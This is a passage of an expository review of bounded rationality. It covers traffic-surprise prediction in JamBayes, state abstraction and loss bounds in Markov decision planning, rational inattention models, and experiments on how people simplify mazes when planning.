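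The service covers 22 places where traffic often jams. It predicts when a jam will clear or when a clear road will jam, using road sensors, accident reports, weather, the calendar and the times of sports events. Horvitz and colleagues trained it on three-quarters of 15 months of data and tested it on the rest, counting a prediction as correct if it was within 15 minutes. On average across the 22 places, it was right 77 percent of the time about when jams would clear and 93 percent of the time about when they would form. Predicting when jams would form was easier than it sounds, because a prediction of "an hour or more" counted as correct whenever the road stayed clear for over an hour.

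For most of the places, a second model could predict when the main one was likely to be wrong, and the phone would then add a question mark to the forecast.

To identify surprises, JamBayes uses a simple model of what a commuter expects. For each place and each 15-minute period of the week, it records how often the road is jammed, taking account of weather and holidays. If the current state of the road has a probability of 0.10 or less under this model, the service marks it as surprising. A jam on a Sunday afternoon or an open road at rush hour may qualify. Horvitz and colleagues compare this approach with Vista, which also combined a detailed model of the world with a simpler model of what the user believed.

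JamBayes can also predict surprises. It learned to do this from past surprises and the conditions 30 minutes before each one. For example, after an accident at one place on Interstate 5 at certain times of day, there was a 50 percent chance of unusually light traffic at a place across Lake Washington half an hour later. A commuter who heard about the accident would be unlikely to predict this.

At many of the 22 places, the service could predict about half of the surprises 30 minutes ahead while raising false alarms in about 5 percent of the cases without a surprise. The share of alerts that are right depends on how common surprises are. If surprises occur in 2 percent of cases, 1,000 cases contain 20 surprises. The service predicts ten of them and raises 49 false alarms, so only about one alert in six is right. If surprises occur in 10 percent of cases, slightly more than half of the alerts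 are right.

A rare event also isn't necessarily worth an alert. An unexpected jam matters much more to a driver who can take another road or leave later than to one who can do neither. JamBayes let users limit alerts to their own routes and hours, but it didn't calculate whether a surprise would change their plans.

It used the same model of expectations for everyone, although a sports fan may expect traffic after a game when her neighbor does not. Horvitz and colleagues suggested letting users choose among several models or adjust the threshold of 0.10. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), which applies models of surprise from cognitive science and neuroscience to the behavior of road users, emphasizes that the same event can surprise one observer more than another.

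## From 1994: simplified planning problems with a bounded loss

A robot that runs errands makes a long series of decisions, whereas a flight controller who stops an engine burn makes only one. Each of the robot's actions changes the situation in which it has to choose the next. In 1994 two researchers at the University of British Columbia presented a way to simplify such problems, using the utility span that Horvitz and Klein had proposed for single decisions. Dearden and Boutilier (1997), in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, give the full method and prove a limit on the loss the simplification can cause.

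### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is a model of a series of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s) for each step spent in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. A reward n steps in the future counts γⁿ times as much as one now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the *discount factor*. One can think of it as the chance that the process continues for another step. The value of a state under the best policy is

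V(s) = R(s) + γ · max Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the maximum runs over the actions and the sum over the next states. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total.

Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, so a full table of probabilities for a single action has more than a million entries. A standard solution method, *policy iteration*, repeatedly calculates the value of a policy in every state and then improves the policy. Calculating the values usually takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so an extra variable makes this step take about eight times as long.

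### A robot that fetches coffee

Dearden and Boutilier illustrate their method with a robot that buys coffee across the street. In a simplified version, it is always raining and four variables describe the situation: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot is holding coffee, whether the robot is wet and whether it has an umbrella. At each step the reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry. The robot can fetch coffee, deliver it or take the umbrella. Its actions always work, but fetching coffee without the umbrella makes the robot wet, and it stays wet.

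The method begins with the variables that affect the reward directly. Knowing only whether the user has coffee leaves the reward uncertain by 0.2, while knowing only whether the robot is wet leaves it uncertain by 0.8. The method therefore keeps the variable for the user's coffee.

Next, the program adds any variable that influences one it has already kept through some action. Delivery works only if the robot is holding coffee, so the program also keeps the variable for whether it is. The program repeats this step until it finds nothing more to add, then drops the other variables. The robot can fetch coffee with or without the umbrella, so the umbrella affects only wetness. The program therefore drops both wetness and the umbrella, which reduces 16 states to four.

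Each group of states gets the midpoint of its members' rewards, which is 0.9 if the user has coffee and 0.1 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the value once the user has coffee is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. When the robot is holding the coffee, the value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, and before the robot has the coffee, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.48. The best policy in the small problem is to fetch the coffee and deliver it.

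Finally, the robot uses this policy in all 16 original states, whether or not it is wet or has an umbrella. If it starts dry and without an umbrella, its true rewards are:

| Plan | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, deliver | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.68 |
| Take umbrella, fetch, deliver | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 7.83 |

The simplification costs the robot 1.15.

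### How a small error builds up

In a single decision, ignoring wetness could lose at most 0.2. But a wet robot loses 0.2 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.8. It gains 0.65 because the coffee arrives one step sooner.

The general limit follows from the same sum. Let δ be the largest reward span in any group. A midpoint reward is wrong by at most δ/2, and the reward in the starting state is the same whatever the robot does. Using midpoints therefore misjudges the total for any policy, compared with other policies from the same start, by at most

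(δ/2) · (γ + γ² + …) = γδ / (2(1 − γ)).

The policy from the small problem has the highest total when one uses midpoints, because the dropped variables affect neither the midpoints nor the kept variables. As with a single decision, the loss is at most twice the amount by which midpoints can misjudge a total:

γδ / (1 − γ).

For the coffee robot this is 1.8, and the loss can be that large. Once the user has coffee, all actions have the same value in the small problem. If the program happens to choose fetching, a dry robot without an umbrella will go out into the rain for nothing and lose the full 1.8.

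| Discount factor | Limit on the loss when δ = 0.2 | Highest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 100 |

The limit and the total reward at stake both grow as the future matters more. However, Dearden and Boutilier point out that a loss within the limit may still be most of what the robot could have earned. If the coffee shop were closed, the robot could earn at most 2, by staying dry, and going out would lose 1.8 of that.

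Dearden and Boutilier note that their analysis can also supply a limit for Horvitz and Klein's single decisions.

### Results on larger problems

The paper's own version of the example has six variables, including location and rain, and actions that sometimes fail. The method reduces the 64 states to eight and takes 2 percent of the time the full problem takes. It picks an optimal action in every state but one, where the robot should get the umbrella but goes straight out for coffee. The paper's figures imply that this mistake reduces the value of that state from 15.66 to about 12.6, a loss of about 3.1, which is within the limit of 3.8.

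A larger coffee problem has 2,048 states. The user also wants a bun and the mail, which are worth less than coffee, and staying dry is worth least. Solving the full problem took 1,588 seconds, and the best policy's values ranged from 22.4 to 42.0.

| States kept | Goals ignored | Time (seconds) | Average loss | Largest loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Bun, mail, staying dry | 0.34 | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
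| 64 | Mail, staying dry | 1.03 | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | Staying dry | 9.74 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

This problem suits the method because its goals differ in importance and mostly depend on separate variables. A second test, about shaping, painting and joining two objects, was less favorable. The only available simplification reduced 512 states to 32, and the average loss was 5.99 on a scale from 0 to 20.

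### Improving the plan as time allows

A program that has solved a small problem can use the answer as a starting point for a larger one. Policy iteration on the 2,048-state problem took 588 seconds, 37 percent of the usual time, when it started from the 64-state policy. It took 1,106 seconds when it started from the more accurate 256-state policy. Dearden and Boutilier had no way to predict which starting point would be fastest.

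The robot can also improve its choice in its current state by looking a few steps ahead in the full problem. It uses the small problem's values to estimate how good the states at the end of those steps are. If it has to act before the search finishes, it can follow the simplified policy.

In the problem of joining two objects, looking one step ahead gave an average value of 12.23, and looking two steps ahead gave 18.11, close to the optimal 18.17. Two-step search took 38 milliseconds per state. Four-step search took 31 seconds and did slightly worse, at 18.02, because it chose badly in a few states.

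A robot saves a lot of computation by carrying out each action before searching for the next. In a coffee problem with 256 states, choosing ten actions this way with three-step search took half a second. Planning for every possible outcome in advance took 2,780 seconds, or seven seconds if the robot stored the choices it had already worked out.

### Weak influences

The method keeps every variable that influences a kept one, however slightly. Suppose a wet robot has a 10 percent chance of spilling the coffee when delivering it, while a dry robot never spills it. The method then has to keep wetness and the umbrella, because the umbrella affects wetness, so the simplified problem again has all 16 states.

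Dearden and Boutilier therefore suggest ignoring some weak influences, for instance by assuming a 5 percent chance of a spill whether or not the robot is wet. The limit becomes γ(δ + Δ) / (1 − γ), where Δ is the total error in the probabilities multiplied by the largest difference in value between the possible outcomes. But the program can't calculate the outcomes' values until it has solved the problem.

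It could use the largest possible difference, which is 10 for the coffee robot. The errors in the chances of success and of a spill add to 0.1, so Δ is 1 and the limit is 0.9 × 1.2 / 0.1 = 10.8. This limit is useless because no policy can earn more than 10. Dearden and Boutilier acknowledge that they had no wholly satisfactory way to decide which weak influences to ignore.

### Which states can be merged?

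Dropping a variable everywhere can also be too crude. Suppose a robot gets a reward for locking a door, but only at night. It needs to distinguish three cases, which are day, night with the door locked, and night with the door open. Dropping the lock variable would merge the two night cases, but keeping it everywhere would also split the day into two cases for no benefit.

Later researchers studied which individual states a planner can safely merge. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organized earlier proposals into five criteria. Several of them use the *action value* Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize what each criterion preserves, both for planning and for *Q-learning*, a method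 that learns action values from experience without a model:

| What merged states must share | Is the merged problem's best policy optimal in the full one? | Does Q-learning find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The model: rewards and chances of reaching each group | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may keep changing |
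| Only the best action | Not always | Not always |

Criteria lower in the table allow more merging. The last criterion fails because the same action can be best in two states even when one state is more desirable to reach than the other. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors. Each door leads to a room with a button, and pressing the button is the best action in either room. The button behind door 1 gives a reward of 1 and the one behind door 2 gives 0.2, but choosing door 2 also earns 0.1 immediately.

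With γ = 0.9, door 1 is worth 0.9 and door 2 is worth 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28. If the planner merges the rooms and averages their rewards, pressing the button appears to be worth 0.6 in both. Door 1 then seems to be worth 0.54 and door 2 seems to be worth 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64, so the robot picks the wrong door. Merging the rooms would have done no harm if the robot were making a single decision inside one of them.

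Walsh and colleagues compare the criteria in a grid world where the state consists of two coordinates, a color, and a counter. Changing the color is never worthwhile, but the penalty is larger for some colors than for others. Preserving all the optimal action values therefore requires both coordinates and the color, while preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. One coordinate is enough to preserve the best action alone, but planning with only that coordinate leads to a worse policy.

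### Merging states that are nearly alike

In many problems, no two states are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merge states if the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε. They prove that the loss is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) appears twice because error accumulates both in the calculated action values and in the agent's choices. Averaging over merged states can introduce an error of up to ε at every step of the calculation, so the merged problem's action values may be wrong by up to ε / (1 − γ). The agent may therefore choose an action that is worse than the best one by up to twice that amount, and it may do so again at every later step.

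Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives a bound of 200, which is uninformative because no policy can earn more than 100.

One can also merge states with similar models. Suppose their rewards differ by at most ε_R, and their chances of reaching each group differ by at most ε_P in total. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the limit

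2ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_P · R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. If both errors are 0.01, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the reward error contributes 0.2 and the transition error 0.9. Mistakes about where actions lead can thus do more damage than equally large mistakes about rewards. The coffee robot's simplified problem has exact transitions, which is why its limit contains only one factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

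Abel and colleagues tested merging states by their action values on five small problems. In a random problem with 100 states, exact merging did not reduce the number of states, and looser merging gradually reduced both the number of states and the value of the policy. In a taxi problem, merging did not lower the policy's value up to an ε of about 0.025, beyond which it dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the loss of information that the taxi needs to reach its goal, since it receives no reward unless it gets there.

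Merging states also helps an agent that has to learn its model from data, because each group has more observations than a single state. If 100,000 observations are spread evenly over the states and seven actions, the agent has about seven observations of each action in each of 2,048 states, but about 446 in each of 32 groups. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) derives a limit on the loss that is the sum of an error from merging and an error from limited data. In this example, merging makes the data error about ten times smaller. The paper's method starts with coarse groups and switches to finer ones when the data show that the coarse model's values are wrong by more than chance would explain.

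### Learned models that keep only what matters for value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's learned model only has to give correct results in the calculations the agent will use it for, whereas agents usually learn models by trying to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same expected reward plus discounted value of the next state for every policy and value function in those sets.

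Suppose three possible next states have values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and an action leads to the first or the third with equal probability. A model that always predicts the second state is wrong every time, but it gives the correct average value of 0.5. If the agent later gets a new goal under which the second state is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the same model will predict a value of 1 when the true value is 0. As one adds policies and value functions to the set, fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left. The saving therefore depends on knowing the agent's future goals, just as the trash-collecting robot's groups depended on its utilities.

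Grimm and colleagues also show that a model with limited capacity may miss a value-equivalent solution if it is trained to predict states accurately. They argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of systems such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in this kind of training. The training penalizes the squared difference between predicted and observed values, so if the model generates random next states, the average penalty also includes the variance of those states' values.

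Suppose the second state in the example has a value of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The true model predicts the right average, but its variance adds 0.25 to the penalty. A model that always predicts the second state is wrong by 0.1, which adds only 0.01, so training selects the wrong model. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating their variance and subtracting it. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values one step ahead, although random models performed better in some of their experiments.

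An agent may not need accurate values. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) describes agents that learn which past observations to keep in memory. In a T-shaped maze, an agent can learn the best policy from a memory too compressed to preserve the usual values. The memory still has to preserve the ranking of policies from better to worse.

Other recent work applies the theory to understanding agents. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the concepts an agent uses to describe its situation as a way of merging states, and obtains guarantees about the resulting decisions by requiring merged states to have nearly equal action values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies how to recover an agent's model of the world from its action values, policy and rewards. The three-state example shows why this is difficult, since many different predictions give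 the same average of 0.5.

### The cost of finding the groups

The milling-machine system of 1994 considered the effort of changing its model but did not bound the loss from using a coarse one. The later theory bounds this loss but usually leaves out the effort of finding groups of states to merge. Abel and colleagues observe that exact merging often requires solving the full problem first, which defeats its purpose. They hoped that approximate merging would avoid this, but in their experiments they still solved each problem before merging its states.

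Dearden and Boutilier largely avoid this work. Their program finds the relevant variables from the descriptions of the actions, in time that doesn't grow with the number of states. But someone has to write those descriptions, and choosing the best set of goals to keep can require comparing every combination. They suggest adding one variable at a time, which can miss the best combination.

Another solution is to reuse the groups. Jong and Stone remark that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies" and propose finding groups in easy problems and applying them to hard ones. Walsh and colleagues extend this by solving several sample problems, finding which variables matter in each, and keeping all of those variables in new problems of the same kind.

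If solving one problem in full takes 1,588 seconds and solving its simplified version takes ten, the groups save no time on the first problem and 1,578 seconds on each later one. But the guarantees of Walsh and colleagues require many sample problems. With only a few, the program may drop a variable that a later problem needs.

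## From 2003: how people choose what to attend to

The robots in the last section simplify because a programmer gave them a method for it, but people simplify too. For example, a traveler planning a subway trip looks at a few lines on the map and ignores the rest. Starting in 2003, economists, and later psychologists, asked whether people ignore the details that they should ignore according to a theory of this kind. To find out, they had to set a penalty for using attention. Some made the penalty increase with the amount of information a person takes in, and others with the number of things she keeps in mind.

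### A price per bit

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treats a person's attention as a communication channel with limited capacity, like a telephone line between what she could observe and what she does. All the facts may be available to her, but using them takes up capacity. In the version that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, set out, she chooses how her action A should depend on the state H so as to maximize

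expected utility − λ · I(A; H),

where λ is the price of one bit and I(A; H) is the *mutual information* between action and state. This is the information gain from the earlier discussion of sensors, measured here by how much her action reveals about the state. The solution is

P(A | H) = P(A) · 2^(u(A, H)/λ) / Σ P(B) · 2^(u(B, H)/λ),

where the sum runs over the actions B, and P(A) is how often she takes action A overall. In every state she favors the better actions, but she also leans toward whatever is usually a good idea.

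In the earlier example of the patient with chest pain, the probability of illness is 0.3. The doctor can read the patient's chart as closely as she likes, but 0.3 is deducted for each bit of information she gets from it. Under the best policy, she treats half of all patients. If the patient is ill, treating is better by 0.9, so its weight is 2³, or 8 to 1, and she treats 89 percent of the time. If the patient is healthy, treating is worse by 0.3, so its weight is 1 to 2, and she treats 33 percent of the time.

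She takes in 0.206 of the 0.881 bits she would need to be certain. Her expected utility is 0.87, and subtracting 0.062 for the information she takes in leaves 0.808, compared with 0.76 for treating everyone without opening the chart. Her mistakes are random, but she has chosen to miss few ill patients and treat many healthy ones. If the deduction rose above about 1.6 per bit, she would do best not to look at all.

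When this doctor decides to treat, the probability of illness is 0.53, and when she decides not to, it is 0.07. The theory also predicts that both figures would stay the same if the overall probability of illness rose to 0.4. The only change would be that she treated 71 percent of the time instead of 50.

If the price per bit is constant, a person's accuracy at one prize determines what it should be at another. Suppose she has to say which of two equally likely patterns is on a screen, and she is right 80 percent of the time when a correct answer wins $1. Her odds of being right are 4 to 1, so her price must be $0.50 per bit. Doubling the prize squares the odds to 16 to 1, so for $2 she should be right 94 percent of the time.

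Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested such predictions in the laboratory. People did pay more attention when more was at stake, but not in the way they would if every bit of information took the same effort. The results fitted better with a more general model in which people can respond more flexibly to incentives and some states are harder to tell apart than others. The second feature makes sense for perception, because if every bit took the same effort, telling 50 dots from 51 would be no harder than telling 50 from 100.

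### A price per variable

Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, starts by observing that thousands of facts, such as interest rates in Hungary, could bear on a decision, and that a sensible person never thinks about most of them. In the model, she gives each variable an amount of attention m between 0 and 1. At 0 she assumes the variable has its usual value, and at 1 she sees its true value. In between, she notices only the fraction m of any change from the usual value.

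Let v be a variable's importance, meaning how much it varies multiplied by the square of its effect on the best choice. When the loss from a mistake grows with the square of the mistake, partial attention costs ½(1 − m)²v on average. If attention itself costs κ · m, the best amount is

m = 1 − κ/v, or 0 if that is negative.

With κ = 0.1, a family planning its spending might give attention of 0.9 to its wages (v = 1), 0.6 to interest rates at home (v = 0.25), and 0 to Hungarian interest rates (v = 0.04). Such selective attention leads to a form of money illusion. If all prices and wages rise by 10 percent, a worker who notices his raise but not the higher price of bread will think work now pays better and will work more.

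The two ways of measuring attention lead to different mistakes. Sims's doctor sometimes treats and sometimes doesn't when patients are identical, whereas Gabaix's worker underreacts by the same fraction every time. The measures can also give different amounts of attention for the same task. Suppose ten lamps are always all on or all off. Learning the state of all ten takes one bit, the same as for a single lamp. But if we measure attention by the number of things in mind, ten lamps take ten times as much as one.

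### Planning a route through a maze

In psychology, the most detailed test of a price per item is Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. Their theory, *value-guided construal*, concerns a person who plans a route past obstacles. She first selects some of the obstacles, a set they call a *construal*. She then plans as though the others didn't exist and follows that plan in the real maze. The value of a construal c is

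VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step on the way to the goal costs 1.

Suppose an upper route looks ten steps long but an obstacle blocks it, while a lower route takes 14 steps. Someone who leaves the obstacle out of their construal walks into it and gets stuck. Someone who includes it takes the lower route, for a value of −15, which is −14 for the steps and −1 for including the obstacle. A second obstacle stands beside the lower route without blocking it, and including it too would lower the value to −16. The best construal therefore includes only the first obstacle, even though the person never goes near it and walks past the second.

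Ho and colleagues ran the experiments online with mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Each had a cross-shaped wall in the center and a new arrangement of obstacles, seven of them in the first experiment. Participants moved a dot to the goal with the arrow keys and earned a small bonus for doing so without long pauses. After exclusions, the five experiments had 825 participants. The last column shows how much the response changed when the model's probability of including an obstacle rose by one standard deviation:

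| Experiment | Participants | Measure of attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles always visible | 161 | Rated awareness, from 0 to 1 | +0.13 |
| Obstacles vanish at the first move | 162 | Rated awareness | +0.12 |
| Important obstacles far from the best route | 78 | Choosing the obstacle's true location from two | Odds × 1.9 |
| Same mazes | 78 | Rated awareness | +0.18 |
| Obstacles hidden until the mouse passes over them, first mazes | 167 | Whether the person looked | Odds × 2.0 |
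| Same, with important obstacles far from the best route | 179 | Whether the person looked | Odds × 2.2 |

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, including the penalty of 1 per obstacle, so they could not adjust the penalty to fit the answers.

People might remember some obstacles better merely because they stand out, or because the dot passed close to them. The researchers tested this with two new groups. One looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but only to watch for a red dot. The other steered through the mazes by following a trail of crumbs, which required no planning. Controlling for both groups' answers reduced the model's link with awareness in the harder mazes by about two-thirds, from 0.175 to 0.054, but reduced its link with correct recall by only a tenth. Recall is therefore the better evidence that planning, rather than seeing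 or moving, determined what people kept in mind.

Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors. Two came from search programs that plan with the full maze and examine promising routes first, so they run into some obstacles more often than others. Two came from a theory in which people represent each place by where they are likely to go next from there. The remaining six were simple measures, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the route.

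In the first two experiments, distance from the route was the best predictor of awareness. Removing it from the combined analysis of the first experiment worsened a standard measure of fit by 1,080, compared with 499 for removing value-guided construal. Value-guided construal was the best predictor for the seven other measures, including all those from the mazes designed to separate importance from distance.

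Ho and colleagues conclude that people optimally balance simplicity and usefulness, but the results support a weaker claim, that people attend more to obstacles that matter for the plan. Their program found the best construal of a maze with seven obstacles by solving all 128 simplified versions of it, which is far more work than solving the real maze once. Merging states in planning problems has the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues say their procedure is not meant to describe what happens in the mind.

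### Spillover and rigidity

Later experiments found regular departures from the model. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyzes the first two experiments and adds a new one, in which 35 people planned for six seconds while a camera tracked their eyes. Awareness of an obstacle rose with awareness of its two nearest neighbors and fell with awareness of the two farthest away. Value-guided construal does not predict this. People seem to attend to an area and so notice whatever is in it.

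The researchers therefore averaged the model's prediction for each obstacle with its predictions for other obstacles within three squares. This version fitted all three sets of data better. In the new experiment, however, the improvement came only from mazes with important obstacles on both sides. When the important obstacles were all on one side, people came closer to the original model and finished faster.

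Participants solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the model's predictions, which also seems to count against the idea that the model describes efficient planning. But the mazes were easy. People solved 95 percent of them within 20 seconds and with at most nine moves more than the best route, so a poor construal may have done little harm. Testing whether good construals help would require mazes that people often fail to solve.

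People may also hold on to a simplification that no longer fits. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which participants could choose among different families of simplified representation. A model with penalties for complexity and for switching explained their good choices, their poor ones and their reaction times. For example, suppose a new way of looking at a maze would save three steps on each attempt, but switching to it takes as much effort as five steps. A person with one attempt left should keep the old way, even though this looks stubborn from outside, while a person with two attempts left should switch.

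The information people appear to leave out also depends on what the task requires. In *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), participants judged which color dominated a display. Their answers fit a model that kept only the most likely color when the task demanded little, the two most likely colors when it demanded more, and probabilities for all four in the hardest version. Simple behavior on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a person can't represent more.

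### A picture built during planning

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose a way to simplify without first comparing simplifications. In their model, a person starts with almost nothing in mind and imagines a route to the goal. She follows it step by step, checking each square against the maze in front of her. When an obstacle is in the way, she adds it to her mental picture and plans again from there. She gradually forgets obstacles she hasn't needed for a while.

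Suppose a person is choosing between two routes that look equally short, and an obstacle blocks one of them. Under value-guided construal, she always includes that obstacle, because leaving it out risks a bad plan. In the just-in-time model, she notices it only if she happens to try that route first.

Chen and colleagues fitted both models to the earlier maze data. These are the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average responses:

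| Measure | Just in time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of obstacles' locations | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, first set of data | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Looking at hidden obstacles, second set of data | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The two models fit the recall data almost equally well. The new model does clearly better on the hidden obstacles, where mouse movements recorded the search as it happened.

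The researchers then used a different task to separate the models more sharply. Participants saw a ball above an array of bumpers, predicted where it would land, and then had to recall where a bumper had been. In the first version, with 220 participants, both models again did well, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.82. The second version divided the ground into five bins and included two new kinds of bumper. The ball was sure to hit the first kind, but would have landed in the same bin without it. The ball had only an even chance of hitting the second kind, and a hit could change which bin it landed in.

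People remembered the bumpers the ball was sure to hit, whereas value-guided construal predicts better memory for the bumpers that can change the result. With settings carried over from the first version, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and value-guided construal's at −0.65.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people select the most useful details before they start to simulate. It also revives the explanation that awareness is a by-product of searching for a plan, which Ho and colleagues had tested and found weaker. Their search programs ran until they found the best route, whereas the new model stops at the first route that works. Remembering a bumper that made no difference isn't necessarily wasteful, because a person can't know that the bounce won't matter until she has imagined it.

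The just-in-time model avoids the regress of deciding how to decide because it needs only a quick look at the next step. So far its tests have been easy. In both tasks, only one thing moves, everything relevant stays in view, and few objects matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that in a familiar place, such as their hometown, people may start with landmarks they already know are useful.

### Could any behavior count as optimal?

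In a 2015 review in *Science*, Horvitz and the cognitive scientists Samuel Gershman and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed *computational rationality* as a common framework for research on minds, brains and machines. By this they meant choosing the action with the highest expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources that computing uses, in problems where most of the relevant calculations can only be approximate. The review thus treated the expected value of computation, which Horvitz had developed for programs like Protos, as a hypothesis about people as well.

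They took up the idea that people judge probabilities by bringing a few cases to mind. Suppose 70 percent of days like today turn out dry. Someone who doesn't know this figure recalls similar days and goes with the majority. With one remembered day she is right 58 percent of the time, with three 61 percent and with five 63 percent. If a correct guess is worth 1 and recalling each day takes time and effort worth 0.02, she should stop after one. If recalling each day takes only 0.01, she should recall five. A judgment that looks careless may therefore be the best one once time and effort are counted.

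Psychologists such as Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder call a closely related approach *resource rationality*. Critics object that if researchers can decide how much effort attention takes after seeing the behavior, they can call almost anything optimal. For example, they could explain why a person overlooked a vital obstacle by assuming that attention took her a lot of effort, or why she studied a useless one by assuming that it took little.

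Chen and colleagues ran several planning methods on 40 random mazes and scored each by the length of its route, the computing it needed and the number of objects it represented. The best method depended on how heavily the score penalized computing and representing objects. The just-in-time method won under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal won when there was no penalty for computing and a small one for representing objects. Including every obstacle was best when the penalty for computing was large and the one for representing objects was small, so a researcher who could choose the penalties freely could defend any of the three methods.

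In 2020 Lieder and Griffiths described their approach as a method for building models rather than a claim that people are optimal. The researcher states what problem the mind is solving and what resources it has, derives the best method under those limits, and compares it with people's behavior. If the model fails, the researcher revises the assumptions and tests again. This answers the objection only if the revised model has to predict something new. The maze study fixed its penalty for using mental resources in advance, and the ball study applied its existing settings to new scenes. Both studies could therefore have shown a model to be wrong, and the ball study did.

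Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give a more general reply: a test that doesn't assume a particular cost of attention. Suppose a person is right 80 percent of the time for a prize of $1 but only 70 percent of the time for $2. Her expected winnings from one decision at each prize are $0.80 + $1.40 = $2.20. If she swapped the two levels of attention, she would pay the same total cost and win $0.70 + $1.60 = $2.30, so no cost of attention can make her behavior optimal. In simple experiments, Caplin and Dean found that people adjusted their attention to incentives.

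Passing the test doesn't reveal the exact costs. If the same person were right 80 percent of the time for $1 and 90 percent for $2, the extra accuracy could cost her anything from $0.10 to $0.20. If it cost less than $0.10, she would have been more accurate for the smaller prize too. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, say that little is known about the form these costs take.

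Researchers can also keep the person and her costs the same while changing the problem. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022) derives the best planning strategies for someone with limited resources. Familiar shortcuts, such as always exploring the most promising option first, are nearly optimal in some settings but not in others. The researchers tracked participants' mouse movements and found that participants adapted their strategies to the setting. This is harder to explain by choosing costs to fit the behavior, because one set of costs has to account for several patterns of behavior.

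Such models can also be used to work backward from people's actions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses value-guided construal to infer which details people tend to overlook, such as ice. The inference has the same weaknesses as the model. If people build their picture as they go, a person who never imagined the icy route could be mistaken for someone biased against noticing ice.

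### Do everyday categories rest on utility?

Horvitz and Klein presented TUBA, their program for grouping states by utility, and suggested that many everyday categories may also be based on utility. Poh and colleagues also held that categories should serve action, and contrasted this view with approaches that define a category by the properties its members share. Psychologists had already begun to compare goals and similarity as sources of categories, but they had not measured utilities.

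Similarity predicts typicality well for ordinary categories. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis showed in 1975 that people judge a member of a category to be more typical the more features it shares with the other members. For example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin because it shares more features with other birds.

Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people form for a purpose, such as things to take from a burning house. In 1985 he found that for these categories, closeness to an ideal predicted which members people considered typical, while resemblance to the other members did not. For example, the best examples of foods to eat on a diet were those with the fewest calories. For ordinary categories, both ideals and resemblance mattered.

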